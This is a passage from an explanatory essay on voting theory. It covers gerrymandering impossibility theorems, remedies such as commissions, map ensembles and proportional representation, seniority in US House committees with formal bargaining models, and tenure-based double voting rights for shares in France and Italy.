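If the only requirement is that a district elect a candidate whom all its voters support, then a rule that nobody can manipulate by redrawing districts either always elects the same candidate or lets any single voter overturn an otherwise unanimous vote. This holds for any number of candidates. With two candidates, only four rules are possible besides those with a fixed winner. Two of them require unanimous support for one of the candidates. The other two are perverse, because one candidate wins only if everybody votes for the opponent.

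The parity rules also become possible if only districts with a single voter have to follow their voters' wishes. Under one of these rules, a district chooses A if an odd number of its voters do, and A wins the election if an odd number of districts choose A. The total number of votes for A is odd exactly when an odd number of districts have an odd count, so the lines can't affect the result. But this is the odd-number rule from the example with Kim, Lee and Max, which isn't strategy-proof because voters can sometimes gain by lying. A majority vote in districts is strategy-proof, but mapmakers can gain by choosing where to draw the lines.

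The results of Bervoets and Merlin also apply when voters move. Many American students, for example, can choose whether to vote in their home state or where they study. If two voters in different districts swap votes, the effect is the same as if they had swapped places, so a rule that no one could manipulate by redrawing districts would also prevent manipulation by vote swapping.

Districts of very different sizes are unrealistic for the US House. Bervoets and Merlin note that their result for two candidates still holds if every district has exactly two voters, but that their proofs don't extend to larger equal districts without further assumptions. One such assumption is that every district uses the same quota. Suppose A wins a district with at least q votes and the election with at least r districts. A then just wins if it has exactly q votes in each of r districts and none elsewhere.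 Unless A needs only one vote in total or needs every vote, swapping one of its supporters with an opponent from another district can make it lose a district and the election. So when equal districts share a quota, those two extreme rules are the only ones immune to redistricting.

All these theorems apply when the mapmaker can put any voters in the same district. Real districts have to be connected, and many states require compact shapes or discourage splitting towns and counties. These rules leave fewer maps to choose from, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily fair. If the law forbade splitting any row of the 25-voter grid, only Map 1 would be legal, and B would win every seat. Mori also cites two impossibility theorems that take geography into account, one by Puppe and Tasnádi and one by Alexeev and Mixon.

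### Independent commissions

An independent commission takes the choice of map away from the politicians who benefit from it, but voters can't remove the commissioners at the next election. How much self-interest this removes depends on who the members are. Ohio's commission includes elected officials, and Republicans said its 2025 map gave them an edge in 12 of 15 districts, up from ten. No commission can make the choice neutral, because different reasonable maps produce different winners.

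A party also gives up an advantage if it accepts independent commissions in its own states while its opponents keep drawing the maps in theirs. California had such a commission, but its voters set aside the commission's map to counter Texas's map. States face the same dilemma with district lines as with winner-take-all electors. Congress could resolve this dilemma for House elections by requiring commissions in every state, since the Constitution lets Congress regulate how states hold those elections.

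### Comparing a map with thousands of others

Researchers can use a statistical test to look for evidence that a mapmaker aimed to help one party. A computer draws thousands of maps that meet the legal requirements, without using data on how people vote. It then counts the seats each party would win under each map with the same votes. If the official map gives a party more seats than almost all the others do, the mapmaker probably intended it.

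Nine voters in a three-by-three grid can show what such a test measures, because there are only ten ways to divide the grid into three connected districts of three. Suppose four voters prefer A and five prefer B. A's chance of winning two districts depends on where its supporters live:

| Homes of A's four supporters | Maps in which A wins two of three districts |
|---|---|
| A square block in one corner | 4 of 10 |
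| The four corners | 2 of 10 |
| The middles of the four sides | 0 of 10 |

In the first case, a map that lets the minority win looks normal, so it would pass the test. The test detects unusual maps and doesn't rule out any advantage that comes from where people live. Somebody also has to decide how unusual a map must be before a court rejects it, and a party can still choose the most favourable map that passes.

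The test only works if a court is willing to use it. Federal courts don't hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, so it depends on state courts, whose views can change. North Carolina's supreme court struck down a Republican map in 2022, and the replacement drawn by court-appointed experts elected seven members from each party. The court then reversed itself, and the legislature drew a map that elected ten Republicans and four Democrats.

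### Several seats in each district

The theorems assume that each district passes on a single choice, so the votes of its minority don't count beyond the district. Under proportional representation, a district elects several members and divides its seats in proportion to the votes. If the 25 voters form one district with five seats, there are no lines to draw, and A gets two seats and B gets three.

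When a state has several such districts, lines still matter a little because of rounding. With two parties, rounding to the nearest whole seat moves a party at most half a seat from its exact share in each district. Its share of all seats can therefore differ from its share of the votes by at most the following amounts, if all districts have equal turnout:

| Seats in each district | Largest possible gap |
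|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percentage points |
| 3 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 |

Proportional representation in multi-member districts deals with gerrymandering more directly than the other two remedies, because it reduces what any mapmaker can gain, whatever their motives. But voters give up having one representative for a small area. A House district with five seats would have about 3.8 million people, compared with about 760,000 today. Smaller parties could also win seats more easily, so a single party would be less likely to have a majority. Supporters of proportional representation may see that as a benefit.

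A 1967 federal law requires states to elect House members from single-member districts, though Congress could repeal it. Six states have only one seat, so proportional representation would change nothing there unless Congress also enlarged the House.

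## Seniority in Congress and double votes for long-held shares

Each of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives has one vote on the floor, regardless of seniority or the shape of their district. If the others voted by tossing fair coins, any member's vote would decide a measure with probability 3.8%. Powers (2019), in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System*, proves that a senator has more power than a representative whichever index one uses, but her model treats all representatives as equal.

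Members of the House differ widely in their real influence, because long service has made some of them committee chairs and given them a say in which proposals the House votes on. Some companies build seniority into the vote count itself by giving a second vote to shares that the same investor has held for two years.

### How long service came to decide who chairs

Before 1910 the Speaker appointed the House's committees. Joseph Cannon, a Republican who became Speaker in 1903, used this power to reward allies and punish rebels. In 1910 dissident Republicans joined the Democrats to remove him from the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. The next year the House began choosing committee members itself. By custom, members then kept their committee seats from one Congress to the next, and the majority party's longest-serving member on each committee became its chair.

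The custom favored members from safe districts, including many Southern Democrats. The Democratic caucus began voting on its chairs in the 1970s and removed three of them in 1975. After Republicans won the House in 1994, they limited chairs to three terms, or six years, and passed over several senior members.

Neither party's rules now require the longest-serving member to become chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025). In each party, a steering committee nominates most chairs and the party's members vote on them. Democrats make it harder to challenge a sitting chair than to compete for a vacancy. Challengers reach the full caucus only if at least 14 members of the steering committee voted for someone other than the sitting chair or 50 Democrats sign a request. If more than two candidates stand,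 both parties eliminate the one with the fewest votes after each round, so members can sometimes get a result they prefer by not voting for their first choice.

In practice, long service still matters a lot among Democrats. Bennie Thompson has been their top member on Homeland Security since 2005 and Adam Smith on Armed Services since 2011, according to WGAU's *Time for term limits?* (2026). Neither could have stayed so long under the Republican limit. Democrats voted overwhelmingly against a six-year limit in 2022 but took up the question again after winning the House in November 2026. A party panel was due to review term limits on December 4, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026). Political Wire's *Black Caucus Rift Grows Over Seniority Rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Black Caucus, long the main defender of seniority, is now divided.

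Republicans, by contrast, disagree over exemptions from the limit. Three of their 20 chairs showed interest in exemptions, and granting all three would be the most at one time. Political Wire's *Inside the Fierce House GOP War Over Committee Waivers* (2026) quotes a report that a growing number of members want stricter enforcement.

### Choosing what the House votes on

Suppose the House must choose between a large program, a small program and no program, and its members fall into three equal groups:

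| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | large | small | none |
| 145 | small | none | large |
| 145 | none | large | small |

Large beats small, small beats none, and none beats large, each by 290 votes to 145. Whoever chooses which two options go to a single vote can therefore make any of the three win, as with the three proposals that Kim, Lee and Max ranked.

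A chair who has to include all three can still choose the order. Suppose the House votes on two options first, and the winner then faces the third:

| First vote | Option added in the second vote | Winner if everyone votes honestly | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| large or small | none | none | small |
| small or none | large | large | none |
| none or large | small | small | large |

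With honest votes, the option that enters last always wins. But members who look ahead may vote differently in the first round. In the first row, supporters of the large program can foresee that it would lose the second vote to having no program, while the small program would win, so they do better to vote for the small program in the first round. This is consistent with strategy-proofness in the second vote, because only that vote is a final choice between two options, while the first decides which second vote is held.

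The chair can get any of the three results in either case, but needs to know how far ahead members will look. Members may avoid voting strategically because their constituents can see how they voted. In 1956 the House amended a school construction bill to deny money to segregated schools, then defeated the amended bill. Some supporters of school aid may have helped defeat the bill by voting honestly for the amendment, although political scientists disagree about whether the original bill would have passed.

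A chair can also prevent a vote. Howard Smith of Virginia, who led the Rules Committee from 1955 to 1967, delayed civil rights bills by refusing to call meetings. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but members hesitate to defy a chair whose help they may need later. Today the majority party's leader nominates its members of the Rules Committee, including the chair. This has moved much of the control over the floor from senior members to the leadership.

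### Why a majority might vote for seniority

Chairs have these powers only because the other members accept the rules. Experience could justify the arrangement, just as better judgment could justify extra votes for senior professors. McKelvey and Riezman (1992), in *Seniority in Legislatures*, give a different explanation, in which seniority helps legislators get re-elected. Each session in their model has four steps:

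1. Legislators decide by majority vote whether to adopt a seniority rule, which gives senior members a better chance of making the first proposal.
2. A lottery selects a member to propose how to divide a fixed budget among the districts.
3. The legislators vote on the proposal. If it fails, a new lottery selects another proposer, this time with equal chances for everyone.
4. The voters in each district re-elect their legislator or replace him with a newcomer.

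A legislator is senior if voters have re-elected him at least once. Suppose there are two seniors and one junior, and the seniority rule gives each senior a 40% chance of proposing first and the junior 20%. If the first proposal fails, all three are equally likely to make the next one, and each expects a third of the budget. Assuming a second round doesn't reduce the budget's value, the first proposer can win a colleague's vote by offering him one third, and keeps two thirds.

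A member who doesn't propose is equally likely to receive that offer or nothing. A member with probability p of proposing therefore expects a share of

(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p)/2 = 1/6 + p/2

With the rule, each senior expects 36.7% and the junior expects 26.7%. Without it, everyone would expect 33.3%, so the two seniors outvote the junior and adopt the rule.

Suppose voters have re-elected all three legislators. All three are then senior and have equal chances, so each district expects a one-third share. If one district replaces its legislator, the newcomer will be the only junior in the next session, and the district's expected share will fall to 26.7%. Voters can expect this loss because the other two legislators will then gain from the seniority rule and vote for it. Each district therefore keeps its incumbent.

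As long as every district keeps its incumbent, the seniority rule only protects incumbents and doesn't change any district's share of the budget. If all the districts replaced their legislators at once, none would lose money, but no district wants to be the only one to do it, just as no state wants to be the first to give up winner-take-all electors. Congressional term limits would solve this problem by making every district eventually replace its incumbent.

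### First proposals and later ones

The explanation depends on what happens after a proposal fails. *Initial Versus Continuing Proposal Power in Legislative Seniority* (McKelvey and Riezman, 1993) shows that if seniority also determines who makes later proposals, no equilibrium exists in which legislators choose the seniority system and voters re-elect incumbents. Senior legislators would then expect more from another round and demand more for their votes, so proposers would prefer to seek votes from junior ones.

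In the example with three members, this completely cancels the seniors' advantage:

| Chances of 40%, 40% and 20% apply to | Each senior's expected share | Junior's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| no proposals (equal chances) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| the first proposal only | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| every proposal | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the last row, the junior proposes 20% of the time and is the proposer's partner 60% of the time. Each senior proposes 40% of the time and is the partner 20% of the time. A district would then gain nothing by having a senior legislator.

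Eguia and Shepsle (2012), in *Endogenous agendas and seniority advantage*, found that a seniority advantage can survive in every round if the rule gives juniors no chance of proposing. A junior who will never propose has no reason to wait for a later round, so he accepts an offer of nothing. If juniors keep some chance of making later proposals, the advantage has to be limited to first proposals.

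Abhinay Muthoo and Kenneth Shepsle extended the model to let legislators choose how many terms make a member senior. In Shepsle's (2008) summary of the result, the legislator with the median length of service sets the threshold at her own number of terms. Suppose five members have served nine, seven, four, two and one terms. A threshold of four terms creates three seniors, just enough for a majority. A lower threshold would make those three share their advantage with others, and a higher one would exclude the four-term member, whose vote the other two need.

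Eguia and Shepsle go further by letting a randomly chosen legislator propose each member's chance of making the first proposal. In one example with 15 legislators, the fifth most senior designs the rule, which may not give anyone a better chance than a more senior colleague. She gives the five most senior members a 16% chance each, the next three 6.7% each and the other seven none. The three with 6.7% expect the same share of the budget as under equal chances, which is enough to win their votes.

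Muthoo and Shepsle (2014), in *Seniority and Incumbency in Legislatures*, conclude that the effect on re-election may be the main reason for such rules rather than a by-product. The theory shows that a seniority system can sustain itself, but not that legislators must adopt one. Eguia and Shepsle acknowledge that the member who designs the rule could form a majority with other colleagues instead of the senior ones. They regard length of service as a natural way to choose the majority, partly because denying newcomers any power gives districts the strongest reason to keep their incumbents. Members of the House also wanted to be re-elected before 1910, so the model can't by itself explain why the custom became so strict when it did.

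### What a senior member gains for the district

The model also assumes that senior members get more federal money for the places they represent. *Do Powerful Politicians Cause Corporate Downsizing?* (Cohen, Coval and Malloy, 2011) found that when a senator became chair of one of the most powerful committees, the senator's state received 40% to 50% more in earmarks, which are funds that Congress assigns to particular local projects. Earmarks make up a small part of federal spending.

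In *Cardinals or Clerics?*, Berry and Fowler (2016) examined federal spending more broadly. They compared spending in each member's district before and after the member gained a committee post, and found that seats on important committees brought little additional money. The exception was the chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees, who gained more, but only from the programs their own subcommittees fund. This is better evidence about the total benefit to a district, and it suggests that in most cases voters would lose less by replacing a senior member than the theory assumes.

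Chairs may gain more in legislation than in money. Volden and Wiseman (2018) measured how effective each senator was at lawmaking from 1973 to 2015 and found that rank matters less in the Senate than in the House.

Voters may also have to choose between money and policy. Rodet (2014), in *Voter Behavior, Term Limits, and Seniority Advantage in Pork-Barrel Politics*, recreated this choice in a laboratory, using participants' real views on abortion as the policy issue. A senior incumbent could bring them more money but might decide against their views. Voters who keep such an incumbent give up some representation of their views, even when they gain financially.

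### A second vote after two years

In March 2014 France passed the Florange law, partly to strengthen long-term shareholders. A share in a listed French company now carries two votes once the same investor has held it in registered form for two years, unless the company has opted out, which requires two thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. A share loses its second vote when it is sold, but not when it is inherited. Many companies already granted double votes before 2014, but the law made them the default.

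If one investor owns a fraction s of the shares and has double votes on all of them, while nobody else has any, that investor's share of the votes is

2s/(1 + s)

The advantage is smaller if other shareholders also qualify:

| Share of the company | Share of votes if nobody else has double votes | Share of votes if half of the other shares have double votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 12.9% |
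| 20% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 36.4% |
| 40% | 57.1% | 47.1% |

In the middle column, an investor with just over a third of the shares has a majority of the votes. Everyone else is a dummy in decisions that need a simple majority, such as electing directors. A large investor needs even fewer shares to control these decisions when many small shareholders don't vote.

An investor gets the second vote only if he holds the shares for two years and also registers them in his own name. Families, founders and the state usually register theirs. Many foreign funds hold their shares through chains of banks and never register them, so they can own shares for a decade without getting a second vote. Bourveau, Brochet and Garel, in *The Effect of Tenure-Based Voting Rights on Stock Market Attractiveness*, found that foreign institutions reduced their holdings in the companies affected by the new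 default. The law therefore seems to have done more to strengthen existing large shareholders than to attract patient new ones.

Other countries let companies choose whether to adopt such a rule. Since 2014, Italy has allowed double votes for shares held for two years, and Belgium and Spain introduced similar options in 2019 and 2021. In March 2024, Italy began allowing companies to add another vote for each further year, up to ten votes per share after ten years. An investor with ten votes per share would need only 9.1% of the shares for a majority if everyone else had one vote per share.

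In June 2024, France allowed companies entering the stock market to issue shares that carry multiple votes for up to ten years, extendable once by up to five. Founders can have these votes from the first day, so the rule rewards their position in the company rather than how long they have held its shares.

### How shareholders can exploit the waiting period

Once the number of votes each shareholder has is fixed, a decision for or against a proposal is an ordinary weighted vote and therefore strategy-proof. But shareholders can influence the weights beforehand by buying, selling or registering shares, and they can also dispute whether to keep the rule.

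In 2015, before the new default had produced its first double votes, the investor Vincent Bolloré raised his group's stake in the media company Vivendi to 14.5% shortly before a vote on opting out. About half of the votes cast favored keeping one vote per share, well short of the two thirds required. The French state did the same at the carmaker Renault that year, temporarily raising its stake from 15% to 19.7%. The proposal to opt out received about 60% of the votes and failed. By contrast, the shareholders of BNP Paribas, L'Oréal and Vinci voted to opt out.

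Renault's partner Nissan owned 15% of Renault but couldn't vote its shares. With its original 15%, the state had about 18% of the usable votes, and double votes would have raised this to as much as 30%. After months of conflict with Nissan, the state agreed to limit itself to 17.9% of the votes on most decisions. In 2017 it sold the additional shares, a short-term holding that had helped it preserve double votes on its long-held shares.

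A large shareholder can also gain control because somebody else sells. Suppose a family and its business partner have double votes, and the other shareholders don't:

| | Shares | Votes before the partner sells | Votes after the partner sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 34 | 68 | 68 |
| Partner, then buyer | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Others | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Family's share of votes | | 44.2% | 50.7% |

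The sale gives the family a majority without it buying any shares. If the buyer registers the shares, the family loses that majority after two years. Until then it can elect the directors alone, so it has a reason to encourage the partner to sell, and then to schedule important votes before the two years are over. The buyer is like a newly elected member of Congress, who takes over the seat without the predecessor's seniority.

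Double votes make takeovers harder, because a buyer has to pay for shares that lose half their votes in the sale. An owner can avoid this loss by holding the shares through a separate company and selling that company instead. The register still lists the same shareholder, but someone else now controls the votes. Italian law closes this loophole for large holdings by ending the extra votes when control of the holding company changes.

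Hedging is harder to prevent. An investor can keep his shares registered while using financial contracts to pass the risk of a fall in their price to someone else. He still earns extra votes for holding the shares long-term, although he no longer has much to lose if the company does badly.
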